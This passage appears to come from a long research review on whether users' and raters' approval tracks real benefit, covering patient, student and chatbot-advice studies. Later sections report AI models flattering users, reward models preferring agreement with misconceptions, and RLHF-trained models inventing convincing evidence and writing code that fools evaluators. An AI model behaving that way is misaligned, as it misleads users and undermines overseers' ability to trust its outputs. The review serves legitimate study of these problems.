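Hospitals with happier patients often do better, which is puzzling if patients can't judge technical quality. *A systematic review of evidence on the links between patient experience* (Doyle et al., 2013) covered 55 studies and found consistent positive associations between patients' experience and both safety and clinical effectiveness. The outcomes included physical symptoms, deaths, taking medicines as prescribed and going for screening. The review found only some evidence of a positive link for the technical quality of care and for adverse events, such as medication errors.

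A newer review, *Evidence on the links between patient experience and safety* (King, Ainley and colleagues, 2026), is less encouraging. Of the 30 studies it found that related experience to safety, seven showed a consistent positive association, six showed none, and 17 had mixed results, though seven of those 17 leaned positive. No study found that worse experiences went with safer care. King and colleagues rate the certainty of the evidence as very low, and none of the studies was a randomised trial.

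Both reviews are compatible with Chang's result, because patients don't need to assess a diagnosis for good experiences to go with good outcomes. They can see whether a nurse explained the new tablets and whether anyone came when they rang. Those things affect health directly, since patients who understand their tablets are more likely to take them, and those who feel listened to are more likely to mention a worrying symptom. A well-run hospital also tends to be good at many things at once, so patients' opinions of the care they can see are some evidence about the care they can't. But this doesn't help an individual whose considerate doctor has missed a tumour, because the accuracy of a diagnosis remains a credence good.

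The distinction between what patients judge well and what they judge badly is less clear than this suggests. All six studies that found no association used overall satisfaction, as one would expect if a global rating mixes useful observations with general goodwill, but so did five of the seven that found a consistent association.

### Students' ratings and what they learned

Benefit is easier to measure in education than in medicine, because exams measure it fairly directly. The standard design uses a large course split into sections, each with a different teacher but the same final exam. If students learn more from teachers they rate highly, the sections that give higher ratings should also do better on the exam.

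An analysis from 1981 put the correlation between student ratings and learning at 0.43, and universities have cited it ever since to defend the ratings. Uttl, White and Wong Gonzalez (2017), in *Meta-analysis of faculty's teaching effectiveness*, argue that small studies inflated the figure. A study of eight sections needs a very high correlation to reach statistical significance, and journals tend to publish significant results. Across 97 studies, they found an average correlation of 0.23, which fell to 0.12 after a correction for this bias. In the 34 studies that took account of students' prior knowledge or ability, the corrected figure was -0.06, with a confidence interval from -0.17 to 0.07. The ratings were therefore almost no guide to which teacher's students learned more, though they did not reliably favour teachers whose students learned less.

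Random assignment has produced clearer cases in which ratings and outcomes moved in opposite directions. In *Measuring actual learning versus feeling of learning* (2019), Deslauriers and colleagues randomly assigned students in introductory physics courses to a lecture by an experienced, highly rated instructor or to a class that made them work on the material themselves. The content and handouts were identical. Students in the active class learned more but felt they had learned less, apparently because they took the extra effort as a sign of poor learning. Some told the researchers that the class felt "disjointed" and worried that nobody would correct their mistakes, according to The Hechinger Report. *Instructor facilitation mediates students' negative perceptions of active learning instruction* reports a similar pattern in a survey of students' perceptions, in which 67.5% of students in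 classes with a lot of group activity felt they had learned a great deal, compared with 77% in classes with little.

This reversal doesn't always occur. Boedeker, Schlingmann and colleagues (2024), in *Active Versus Passive Learning in Large-Group Sessions in Medical School*, taught 146 second-year students one topic by lecture and another through teamwork on the same kind of cases, in randomised order. Under active teaching, the students scored 0.27 standard deviations higher on a test and rated their feeling of learning 0.56 standard deviations higher. They had worked in teams during their first year, so they may no longer have taken the effort as a sign that they were learning poorly. Deslauriers and colleagues note that students can discover the value of active classes for themselves over a semester.

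Boedeker and colleagues also split the students by their previous grades, a rare test of whether the people with most to gain are the worst judges. Active teaching raised the stronger half's test scores by 0.05 standard deviations and their feeling of learning by 0.48. For the weaker half, the estimates work out at 0.48 and 0.64. The weaker students gained much more from active teaching, and their impressions matched their results more closely. These estimates are rough because the study had 146 students, but they give no sign that students who need more help are worse at judging it.

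Benefits that arrive later are harder for students to see. *Does Professor Quality Matter?* (Carrell and West, 2010) used records from the US Air Force Academy, which assigns students to teachers at random, sets common exams and requires everyone to take follow-on courses. Teachers whose students did well in the current course got better ratings, but those whose students did well in the follow-on courses got worse ones. One explanation is that some teachers prepare students narrowly for the exam while others demand deeper, less pleasant work. If so, ratings collected at the end of the first course reward narrow preparation.

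Braga, Paccagnella and Pellizzari (2014), in *Evaluating Students' Evaluations of Professors*, found the same reversal at Bocconi University in Italy, again with random assignment. Ratings agreed better with teachers' effectiveness in classes with more high-ability students. This fits the worry about weaker students but conflicts with Boedeker's estimates, although Braga and colleagues measured performance in later courses, while Boedeker used a test straight after class.

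### Health literacy

Health literacy, the ability to find, understand, appraise and use health information, is the trait most likely to link needing help with judging it poorly. Researchers measure it with performance tests, which set a task such as reading a nutrition label and answering questions about it, or with surveys, which ask people how difficult they find things like judging the pros and cons of a treatment. Surveys are cheaper, but they miss the people whose feedback would mislead a developer, because someone who wrongly believes that they understand medical advice will score well.

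Low health literacy is common in both performance tests and self-reports. The usual source for American figures is still a 2003 performance test, reported in *The Health Literacy of America's Adults* (Kutner, Greenberg and colleagues, 2006). It placed 36% of adults, and 59% of those aged 65 or over, in the lowest two of four levels. Average scores also fell with each step down in self-rated health. More recent American data cover general literacy. In the OECD's 2023 Survey of Adult Skills, 28% of American adults scored at or below the lowest numbered level, up from 19% in 2017. In Europe, the HLS19 survey of 17 countries between 2019 and 2021 classed 46% of respondents as having low health literacy, based on self-reports.

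Low health literacy is fairly consistently associated with worse health. In *Low Health Literacy and Health Outcomes*, Berkman, Sheridan and colleagues (2011) reviewed 96 studies and linked it to more hospital stays and emergency visits, fewer flu vaccinations, more trouble taking medicines correctly and, among older people, higher mortality. Illness, age and poverty contribute to both low literacy and bad outcomes, so low literacy doesn't cause all of these differences. Whatever the cause, patients with greater health needs still tend to be less able to understand health information.

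The evidence that low literacy leads people to misjudge information is much weaker. Diviani, van den Putte and colleagues (2015), in *Low Health Literacy and Evaluation of Online Health Information*, found 38 relevant studies, but only four looked at health literacy itself. The others used stand-ins such as education or general reading skill. People with lower literacy were worse at evaluating online health information and trusted it less. The evidence on whether they rated its quality higher or lower was inconclusive.

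Lower trust may limit the damage, since someone who distrusts everything online will rate good and bad answers alike, which is closer to random error. Trust in doctors may work differently. Jerant and colleagues found that college graduates had 25% lower odds of being among the most satisfied patients than people who had not reached high school. Being easily pleased does not distort a comparison of two answers, because it raises the user's opinion of both. It would distort thumbs ratings only if the model could detect which users were easily pleased. Jerant and colleagues also found that people in poor health were as likely to be highly satisfied as people in excellent health, and that both groups were more satisfied than those in between.

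Low literacy is common among sick people, but this doesn't establish that they are worse at judging their care, because two correlations can combine to produce a much weaker one. For illustration, if health and literacy had a correlation of 0.3, literacy and judging ability also had a correlation of 0.3, and literacy were the only link between health and judging ability, then health and judging ability would have a correlation of just 0.09. The evidence for a negative correlation between need and judging ability is suggestive, mostly indirect and not very consistent. The evidence that people in general misjudge technical quality is considerably stronger.

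### What carries over to chatbots

Chatbot users almost certainly have the same difficulty judging technical content. A user reading medical advice is no better able to check it than Chang's patients were, and is often less able, because nobody has examined the user. Students probably also make the same mistake about effort when they use chatbots. They could rate a chatbot that makes them work through a problem below one that gives them a fluent solution, at least until they have had time to notice the difference.

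The reassuring findings of Doyle and colleagues may not apply to chatbots. In a hospital, clear and considerate communication takes time and organisation, so it is some evidence that the hospital is competent in other ways. A chatbot can explain a wrong answer as patiently as a right one, and training can improve how it communicates without improving its medical advice. King and colleagues found no study linking safety to fast access to reliable health advice, which is much of what people want from a chatbot.

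Doctors have reasons to resist a patient's wishes, including professional norms, liability and the training that Kambam's clinicians received. When a model is trained on user approval, only its other training can keep it from giving users whatever they want, so ratings could do more damage there than in a clinic.

Much of the argument over Fenton's study arises because it compares people who differ in health and temperament as well as in care. Chatbot developers have better data than hospitals in this respect. In preference data, the same person compares two answers, which removes those differences, though that person may still prefer the wrong answer.

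## Experiments in which people use AI advice and then judge it

In these experiments, researchers randomly assign people to get good advice, bad advice or no AI, so that differences in how sick people were beforehand don't bias comparisons of how satisfied they are. Thousands of people have taken part in such trials with chatbots, but most were members of the general public rather than patients or people in crisis, and most of the chatbots used models from 2024.

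### Automation bias and expertise

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's advice without enough checking, even when it is wrong. Researchers first described it in aviation. It leads to two kinds of mistake. In a commission error, someone acts on wrong advice, for instance by taking a dose that a chatbot miscalculated. In an omission error, someone fails to act because the machine gave no warning, for instance by taking a new painkiller after a chatbot didn't mention that it is dangerous with their blood thinner. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, an article on hiring, gives the formal definition by Mosier and colleagues, which traces both errors to using the machine as a replacement for "vigilant information seeking and processing".

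Omission errors are especially hard to detect from user feedback. A person who took the wrong dose may later find out and press thumbs-down, but someone who was never warned about stomach bleeding has nothing in the response to object to, and may not connect a bleed with a conversation from the week before.

In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed the research and concluded that both novices and experts rely too much on automation, whether alone or in teams, and that training or instructions do not prevent this. They attributed much of the problem to attention, since people check a machine less when other tasks compete for their time.

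Expertise still gives some protection against wrong AI advice. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms alongside suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced and very experienced readers performed about equally well when the suggestions were correct, rating 80% and 82% of the mammograms correctly. When the suggestions were wrong, the inexperienced readers fell to 20% and the very experienced to 46%.

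Whenever people act on advice, knowing less about the subject both raises their stakes and makes them worse at judging the advice. Getting a wrong suggestion instead of a correct one lowered accuracy by 60 percentage points among the inexperienced readers, who could not spot the bad suggestions, and by 37 points among the very experienced readers. *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* reports a similar pattern with real model output. AI diagnoses helped less experienced physicians but not specialists, and biased output wiped out much of the gain. Illness and isolation may not raise stakes and weaken judgment together in this way, so these results do not carry over to every kind of vulnerable user.

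Training people in how AI goes wrong does not seem to be enough to protect them from bad AI advice. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. The 44 physicians had completed 20 hours of training on language models, including how to evaluate the models' output critically. Each then diagnosed six written cases and could consult suggestions from ChatGPT (GPT-4o). For half of the physicians, the researchers had put deliberate errors into three of the six suggestions. About 70% of the participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician, a digest of medical research. The physicians given flawed suggestions put the right diagnosis first in 76.1% of cases, compared with 90.5% for the others. If the errors lowered accuracy only in the three cases where they appeared, accuracy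 in those cases was about 29 percentage points lower.

The trial had no group without AI, so part of that gap may come from physicians missing out on help rather than being harmed. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, describes a simulation with 223 health professionals that did include a baseline, and wrong advice pushed their accuracy well below it. The review also reports that non-specialists and junior trainees agree with wrong advice more often, and that people defer more when an answer is harder to check. The second finding suggests that feedback is less reliable for credence goods such as medical reassurance, whose quality users struggle to judge.

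Doctors also fail to use good advice. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians worked through written cases. Those with access to a language model had a median score of 76%, against 74% for those without, a difference that could easily be chance. The model on its own scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it. Doctors thus accepted wrong suggestions in one trial and gained almost nothing from a model that outscored them in another. Both results are what one would expect if doctors can't easily tell when a model is right.

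People who are confident in their own decisions are less prone to automation bias, according to research cited in PSQH's *Understanding of Human Over-Reliance on Technology*, including a 2012 review of automation bias in healthcare by Goddard and colleagues. A frightened patient with no medical training probably has little such confidence.

People notice some bad advice. *Tailored to you* (2026), a paper on personalised chatbots, cites an experiment by Landes and colleagues in which participants seldom adopted moral advice that came with a poor justification. This tendency protects people against clumsy errors, but less so against a model trained on approval, because such training rewards convincing justifications whether or not the advice is sound. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* notes that adding explanations to AI output does not consistently reduce automation bias and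 occasionally increases trust in wrong recommendations.

### Members of the public with medical questions

Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025), in *People Overtrust AI-Generated Medical Advice despite Low Accuracy*, asked 300 people without medical training to evaluate answers to medical questions. Doctors on an online health platform wrote some of the answers. A language model generated the rest, which physicians sorted into high and low accuracy. Participants could not reliably tell which answers came from doctors. They rated the accurate AI answers higher than the doctors' answers, and the inaccurate AI answers about the same as the doctors'. They also reported a strong tendency to follow the inaccurate answers, some of which were potentially harmful.

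Accurate AI answers were rated higher on average than inaccurate ones, so these ratings carried some information about accuracy. But a reward model trained on them would score an inaccurate answer in the AI's style about as highly as a doctor's answer. The participants were rating answers to other people's questions, as paid raters do.

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, a randomised study published in Nature Medicine in 2026, Bean, Payne and colleagues had people use a chatbot to reach a decision. They gave each of 1,298 adults in the UK up to two of ten scenarios, such as a student who develops a sudden, severe headache on a night out. Participants chose what to do, on a five-point scale from looking after themselves at home to calling an ambulance, and named the medical conditions behind their choice. Three doctors had agreed on the right course of action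 for each scenario, and four others had listed the relevant conditions.

Bean and colleagues randomly assigned participants to one of three chatbots (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or to a control group that could use whatever they would normally use at home. Most of the control group used a search engine or went straight to a trusted website, usually the National Health Service's. The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models to see how well they did without a human user.

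| Model | Right course of action, model alone | Relevant condition named, model alone | Relevant condition named in conversation with a participant |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 64.7% | 94.7% | 65.7% |
| Llama 3 | 48.8% | 99.2% | 67.0% |
| Command R+ | 55.5% | 90.8% | 73.2% |

Participants who used a chatbot named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases, and the control group had 1.76 times their odds of naming one. Chatbot users chose the right course of action in fewer than 44.2% of cases, about the same as the control group. Someone who had pasted the whole scenario into GPT-4o and copied its answer would have done much better than the people who talked with it.

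The chatbots named a relevant condition in roughly two-thirds of conversations, compared with about 95% of the time when they were given the full scenario, partly because participants left out information. In 16 of the 30 transcripts that Bean and colleagues read closely, the participant began with incomplete information, although seven of those participants added more symptoms later. Two people described nearly the same symptoms of a brain haemorrhage to GPT-4o. It advised emergency care for the one who mentioned that the headache had come on suddenly, and told the other to lie down in a dark room.

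The second loss bears more directly on feedback because it happened after the chatbot had given the right answer. A relevant condition came up in two-thirds of conversations but in only about a third of final answers. On average the chatbots suggested 2.21 conditions, of which 34.0% were correct, while 38.7% of the conditions in participants' final answers were correct. If participants took their answers from the chatbot's suggestions, a correct suggestion was only about 1.2 times as likely as an incorrect one to appear in the final answer. At that rate, someone choosing between one correct and one incorrect suggestion would pick the correct one about 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

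In choosing what to do, participants tended to underestimate how urgent their condition was, so their errors were less random than that figure alone suggests. The control group did the same, so the bias seems to come from people rather than from the chatbots. If users rate advice partly by whether it agrees with their own view, they will give lower ratings to a chatbot that correctly tells them to go to hospital.

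Participants had some idea of when they were right, as those who had judged the urgency correctly were more confident on average. They were less good at judging the tool. People who had used GPT-4o were more likely than the control group to say they would recommend language models to friends and family for medical purposes, even though they were no better at deciding what to do and worse at naming the condition. People who had used the other two models were no more likely than the control group to recommend language models. The recommendations were misleading as a comparison between GPT-4o and no chatbot, but a developer using them to compare GPT-4o with Command R+ might still have picked the more useful model, because GPT-4o users also named slightly more relevant conditions than Command R+ users.

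The participants were paid £2.25 to play patients, and someone with a real headache might read the answer more carefully. Low effort can't explain the whole result, though, because the control group received the same pay. Replacing people with simulated patients in such tests would also be risky. When Bean and colleagues had GPT-4o play the patient, it named relevant conditions 61% of the time, but its performance on a scenario did not predict how well people did on it.

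### Approval of flattering advice

Unlike the participants in Bean's study, who had no reason to prefer one diagnosis to another, people asking about a quarrel usually want to be told that the other person was at fault. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, first measured how often 11 AI models give that answer. They used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong, choosing only posts where the community had decided that they were. On average, the models endorsed the poster's actions 51% of the time.

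Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In the first two, participants imagined themselves in one of these conflicts and read a single reply that either endorsed or disapproved of what they had done. In the third, they recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it with a chatbot for eight turns. The researchers had set up the chatbot to be either critical or about as sycophantic as leading commercial systems. The table gives the effect of the sycophantic version in points on a seven-point scale.

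| Experiment | Felt in the right | Willing to repair the conflict | Quality of the answer | Would use it again |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, reply in a warm or neutral tone (804 people) | +2.07 | -1.34 | +0.64 | +0.83 |
| Imagined conflict, reply labelled as human or AI (801 people) | +1.55 | -1.04 | +0.90 | +0.96 |
| Real conflict, live chat (800 people) | +1.03 | -0.49 | +0.46 | +0.61 |

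After the live chat, people who had talked to the sycophantic version felt 25% more in the right and were 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. Across the experiments, participants rated the sycophantic version's answers 9 to 15% higher in quality and trusted it more. When participants wrote to the other person in the conflict, 75% of those who had received criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received endorsement.

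Participants seldom recognised the flattery, and many described the sycophantic model as "objective", "fair" or "honest". In the experiment with labelled replies, the more objective people thought the adviser was, the more its endorsement affected them. Telling them that a reply came from an AI lowered their opinion of it but made no significant difference to how much it influenced them, so an answer can change someone's mind without earning a high rating. Whether the chatbot's tone was warm or neutral also made no difference to how much participants felt they were in the right, so removing the gushing style would probably not solve the problem.

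The preference for sycophancy is modest. If ratings vary as much as the published confidence interval implies, a randomly chosen rating of the sycophantic chatbot in the live chat would be higher than a randomly chosen rating of the critical one about 59% of the time. But the error is systematic, so training can amplify it. If a reward model learned that 59% preference and the original chatbot endorsed the user half the time, training under the idealised formula above would raise the endorsement rate to 59% at an optimisation strength of $k = 1$ and 75% at $k = 3$.

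Cheng and colleagues compared endorsement with disapproval and had no neutral condition, because pilot participants tended to read neutral replies as approval. It is therefore unclear how much of the gap between the two conditions comes from liking flattery and how much from disliking criticism. The distinction hardly matters to a developer, since training on these ratings would discourage honest criticism either way. But it affects the claim that sycophantic answers harm people, because some of the change in attitude may come from the critical chatbot persuading people that they were wrong.

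A more serious problem is that the experiments don't measure whether the advice helped. In the imagined conflicts, the Reddit community's verdict is some reason to think the endorsement was wrong. In the live chats, nobody knew who had been at fault. Some participants may have been right to stand firm, in which case a chatbot that urged them to apologize gave them bad advice. Willingness to repair a conflict is also only an intention, and people may not act on it. The imagined conflicts are therefore better evidence that users approve of answers that mislead them, while the live chats better show that people still prefer endorsement when the problem is their own.

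Each participant also saw only one version, as users do when they give a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Flattery might be easier to spot when raters compare it with a frank reply, as they do for preference data.

### Knowing whether advice made a difference

Judging whether advice helped requires knowing how things would have gone without it. Nobody can observe that, but a control group gives a good estimate. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025), mostly from the UK government's AI Security Institute, used one to test everyday advice. They recruited 2,302 people who broadly matched the British population. Most spent 20 minutes talking to GPT-4o about a problem with their health, career or relationships, while a control group talked to it about a hobby or interest. Two to three weeks later, 95% of participants reported whether they had followed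 the advice and how they were doing.

About 75% of the people who had discussed a problem said they had followed the advice, compared with 60% of the control group, who had received suggestions about their hobbies. Right after the conversation, those who had discussed a problem had slightly lower well-being than the control group, perhaps because thinking about a problem is less pleasant than talking about a hobby. This difference had disappeared by the follow-up. In every group, symptoms of depression or anxiety had risen past a clinical threshold in roughly 6 to 8% of people.

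Luettgau and colleagues also asked participants whether the advice had made them feel better. Those who had followed it scored about one point higher on a five-point scale than those who had not, both in the group given personal advice (1.00) and in the control group given hobby suggestions (0.98). Without the control group, a developer might take this gap as evidence that the personal advice worked. People who followed advice also improved more on the well-being questionnaires, and this was at least as true for advice about hobbies. Acting on any suggestion may lift people's mood, or people who are ready to make changes may both follow advice and feel better. In either case, users' reports that the advice helped did not distinguish advice on a serious problem from hobby suggestions.

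In one comparison, users' ratings and their well-being moved in the same direction. Luettgau and colleagues gave the chatbot access to some participants' personal details, and those participants followed its advice slightly more often (77.7% against 73.6%). Those who followed it rated it slightly more helpful and had slightly higher well-being at follow-up than people whose chatbot lacked the details, but their well-being still did not exceed the control group's.

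Right after the conversation ended, participants also rated it on qualities such as how safe and personally valuable the advice was. Luettgau and colleagues tested whether these ratings predicted following the advice. They did not test whether the ratings predicted later well-being, which would have been the closest thing to a direct test of thumbs ratings. After accounting for people's stated intention to follow the advice, perceived safety and personal value did not help predict whether they followed it. Participants were more likely to follow surprising advice. In an exploratory analysis, they were also more likely to follow advice from conversations with more flattery, although sycophancy overall had no clear effect.

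The trial was also a poor test of whether people can detect dangerous advice, because it included hardly any. A filter checked every message and replaced the ones it judged harmful. Without it, only 22 of the 2,302 participants would have seen a potentially harmful message. Following the advice was therefore usually reasonable.

Programmers can misjudge whether AI helped them, even though they can run the code and see whether it works. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), the research organisation METR studied 16 experienced developers working on 246 real tasks in software projects they knew well, and randomly assigned whether they could use AI on each task. Using AI increased their working time by 19%. The developers had expected it to cut that time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had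 cut it by 20%.

These developers were skilled and well informed, and nobody had flattered them. They could judge the code, but they couldn't judge the time saved without seeing how long the same task would have taken them without AI. Their error of about 40 percentage points suggests that users in general can't reliably say how much a tool has helped them, even when they can assess its output.

AI tools have improved a great deal since then. In a 2026 update, *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, METR reported that developers from the original trial now took about 18% less time with AI, though the uncertainty range still included a small slowdown. METR considered these figures unreliable because many developers had held back tasks that they didn't want to do without AI, which probably hid some of the largest gains. A developer who still believes that AI saves 20%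 of their time may now be about right, but only because the tools improved after they formed that belief, which was false at the time.

### Whether vulnerable users misjudge more

Cheng and colleagues found that none of the participant characteristics they tested, including demographics, personality and attitudes to AI, significantly changed how much people preferred the sycophantic answers. Attitudes to AI did affect how much the answers influenced people in one experiment, where those who viewed AI favourably became more convinced that they were right. The researchers conclude that almost anyone can be susceptible, not only people who are already vulnerable.

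The experiments support the first half of that conclusion better than the second. A study needs far more people to show that an effect is equal in two groups than to show that it exists. In the live chat, the preference for sycophancy was 0.46 points, with a margin of error of about 0.2. With the sample split in half, the margin on the difference between the halves would be about 0.4, so the study would often have missed a difference as large as 0.27 points in one half and 0.65 in the other. For a group that was 5% of the sample, the margin on its own preference would be nearly 0.9 points, about twice the preference in the full sample. The study could therefore have missed a preference several times stronger among a few very lonely participants.

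Luettgau and colleagues found that younger participants, religious believers and frequent chatbot users were more likely to follow the advice, while education made no clear difference. People with moderately severe problems followed advice most often. Among those with the most severe problems, the figure fell to 62%, the lowest of any group. People in serious trouble may be more careful, or advice on serious problems may just be harder to carry out. The stakes of the advice itself had no clear effect, so people did not become more selective when a mistake would do more harm. This counts against the standard reward model's assumption that people judge better as their stakes rise.

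None of these figures measures judging ability directly, since following mostly sound advice is not a mistake. The clearest evidence that some people misjudge advice more than others comes from Dratsch's mammogram study and the studies of junior doctors, in which those who knew less about the subject judged worse. By that standard, nearly all patients are poor judges of medical advice, including healthy and well-educated ones. Health literacy, which might distinguish better judges from worse ones among the public, played no part in the main results of Bean's, Cheng's or Luettgau's trials.

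Wishful thinking is harder to study this way. Bean and colleagues point out that acted scenarios leave out the urgency and stress of being ill. Unlike the Swiss man with double vision, their participants had no reason to hope for a milder explanation. If fear makes people favour reassuring answers, a trial with healthy volunteers will underestimate the error.

The age of the models limits the findings about accuracy more than the findings about people. Bean's study, Luettgau's study and the Pakistani trial all used GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024. GPT-4o also wrote the kind of endorsements that Cheng's participants read in the imagined conflicts. Newer models make fewer medical errors, and they could ask for missing symptoms or put the most likely diagnosis first, which would address much of what went wrong in Bean's study. But users may check newer models less. PSQH cites research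 suggesting that people become less likely to question a system once they think it is right at least 70% of the time.

Suppose an older model gets 30% of its answers wrong and users catch half of those errors, while a newer one gets 5% wrong and users catch a fifth. The share of answers that mislead users falls from 15% to 4%. But users now approve of 80% of the errors instead of 50%, so their feedback is less useful for finding the errors that remain.

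Researchers can't ethically give bad advice to someone who is suicidal or having a psychotic episode to see how they rate it. Luettgau and colleagues deliberately limited their trial to a single short conversation with members of the general public, and they warn against applying its results to vulnerable people who talk to a chatbot for months. Direct evidence about those users has to come mostly from their use of real products.

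## Tests of paid raters and AI judges as substitutes for the user

If users can't tell whether an answer helped them, a developer could have paid raters or AI judges assess it instead. Paid raters have no personal stake in the answer, unlike a user who is frightened by a diagnosis or wants to win a quarrel. AI judges, which are language models prompted to grade another model's answers, can cover far more conversations than people could read. Both avoid the wishful thinking that may affect a sick or lonely user's judgment. Whether they judge better than the user overall depends on their knowledge of the subject and the information they have about the user.

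### Agreeable answers

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) tested whether people other than the user would reward a chatbot for endorsing the user's mistake in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*. They collected 266 misconceptions and wrote messages in which a user stated one and asked for a comment. For each message, five crowd-workers chose between a reply that explained why the user was wrong and a reply that agreed. To make the agreeing reply as persuasive as they could, the researchers generated 4,096 candidates and kept the one that a reward model scored highest. The crowd-workers were not allowed to look anything up.

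The crowd-workers tended to choose the correction, but did so less often as the misconceptions became harder to recognise. The easiest to recognise included the belief that vaccines are dangerous, and the hardest included the belief that strong evidence shows moderate wine drinking is good for health. As outside raters, the crowd-workers lacked the user's motives, but many of them probably shared the user's mistaken belief on the hardest items.

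The reward model for Claude 2, an Anthropic chatbot from 2023, was trained partly on human preferences. For 95% of the misconceptions, it scored a reply that agreed with the user above a correction with no explanation. It usually scored an explained correction above the agreeing reply, but on the hardest misconceptions it still favoured agreement 45% of the time. Some of the apparent preference for agreement may therefore reflect low scores for curt replies. Sharma, Tong and colleagues also used this reward model to pick the best of 4,096 replies from a chatbot told to be sycophantic. On the hardest misconceptions, about 75% of the chosen replies still endorsed the user's mistake. A judge that always favoured truthful replies would have reduced that to about 25%.

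Raters in ordinary preference data also favoured answers that agreed with the user, but only mildly. The team had GPT-4 compare 15,000 pairs of answers on 23 features, such as which was more truthful or more polite, and then used the features to predict which answer the raters had chosen. Agreement with the user's beliefs was consistently one of the best predictors. However, no single feature changed the probability of being chosen by more than about six percentage points, and raters also favoured truthful answers. Training against the Claude 2 reward model increased some forms of sycophancy and reduced others.

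These chatbots are obsolete, but newer models still behave this way. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 versions of openly available models from five families, saved at successive stages of training. Models that had only learned to predict text rarely dropped an answer when the user objected, but every version with further training did drop answers. That training includes imitating example answers as well as learning from preferences, so the result doesn't show how much raters are to blame.

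Most of this research measures what models do rather than how people react. In *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models*, Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025) reviewed the field and criticised it for not evaluating human perception. The experiments by Cheng and colleagues have since partly addressed this.

### Confident answers

Raters also miss plain factual errors, especially in answers that sound confident. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, had one group of crowd-workers score answers from 1 to 5 and another group check the same answers for ten kinds of error. Refusing to answer lowered the overall score most. Factual errors lowered it much less, so a developer who saw only the overall scores could easily overlook them.

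The researchers then gave the models hidden instructions to answer cautiously or assertively. Crowd-workers checked these answers for errors, and the researchers checked them more carefully. The table leaves out refusals.

| Style of answer | Crowd-workers reported a factual error | Researchers found a factual error |
|---|---|---|
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

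Even if every error that the crowd-workers reported was real, they caught only about a fifth of the errors in ordinary answers and less than a tenth of those in assertive ones. They also reported less than a third as many errors in assertive answers as in cautious ones, although the assertive answers contained about twice as many. This error is systematic, because it would have led a developer who trusted their reports to choose the less accurate style.

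The researchers knew what they were looking for, so their checks are an imperfect standard. They checked about 300 answers, roughly 60 per style, so the true difference between cautious and assertive answers is uncertain. The cautious answers also tended to be shorter, which left less room for mistakes. But the 22-percentage-point gap between crowd-workers and researchers on assertive answers is hard to explain by chance.

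Inattention doesn't explain it either. Hosking and colleagues included some answers to a different question, and the crowd-workers scored these lower more than 97% of the time. The instructions also told them to check facts on Google or Wikipedia, but they earned £0.60 for each pair of answers, which at the median hourly pay of just over £13 allows less than three minutes per pair. Crowd-workers also rated the misplaced answers as less factual, although the facts in them were no worse, which suggests that a bad overall impression affected the judgment of accuracy. A good impression could presumably hide errors.

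### Whether training teaches models to fool raters

If raters miss certain errors, training on their approval might teach a model to make more of them. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this on two tasks with known answers. In one, a model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. The 35 human evaluators, mostly teachers, writers, editors and college students, had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the other, ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to decide whether a program worked, and could run it on their own test cases.

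The researchers trained the models with reward signals meant to imitate human approval, and then compared how evaluators judged each model before and after training. Approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, while the share of correct answers barely changed. Evaluators also accepted many more of the wrong answers:

| Task and training signal | Wrong answers accepted before training | After training |
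|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward model built for the task | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, reward model built from general preference data | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, passing the two simplest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

After training, the reading model invented more convincing evidence and contradicted itself less. The programming model wrote code that was harder to read but passed the few simple tests that evaluators tended to try. Evaluators spent about as long on the trained models' output as on output from before training, so they had not become careless.

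A later post for the 2026 ICLR conference, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, casts serious doubt on the reading results. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and found that during training the model received only the beginning of each passage, which in about 86 to 88% of cases was too little to work out the answer. The reward model received none of the passage. The model therefore had almost no way to earn rewards through correct answers, so the main thing it could learn was to sound right.

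Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with general preference data, but supplied the full passages, used a newer model and let it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the model showed no sign of gaining reward at the expense of accuracy. When they cut the passages again but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed close to chance, but they still did not see reward rise as accuracy fell. The original effect therefore seems to depend on details of the set-up. They did not repeat the tests with human evaluators or retrain the programming model, whose task descriptions had also been cut short in roughly a third of cases.

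Wen's team told Chandna and colleagues that it had limited the information deliberately, since real raters can't check everything either. That is true of many raters, but a developer would not normally hide the passage from the model as well. Chandna and colleagues accept that training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead, and that this has happened in commercial chatbots trained on users' feedback, but they question how often it happens with paid annotators. On present evidence, a model is probably much less likely to learn to fool raters if it can earn their approval by being right.

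### Time, expertise and agreement

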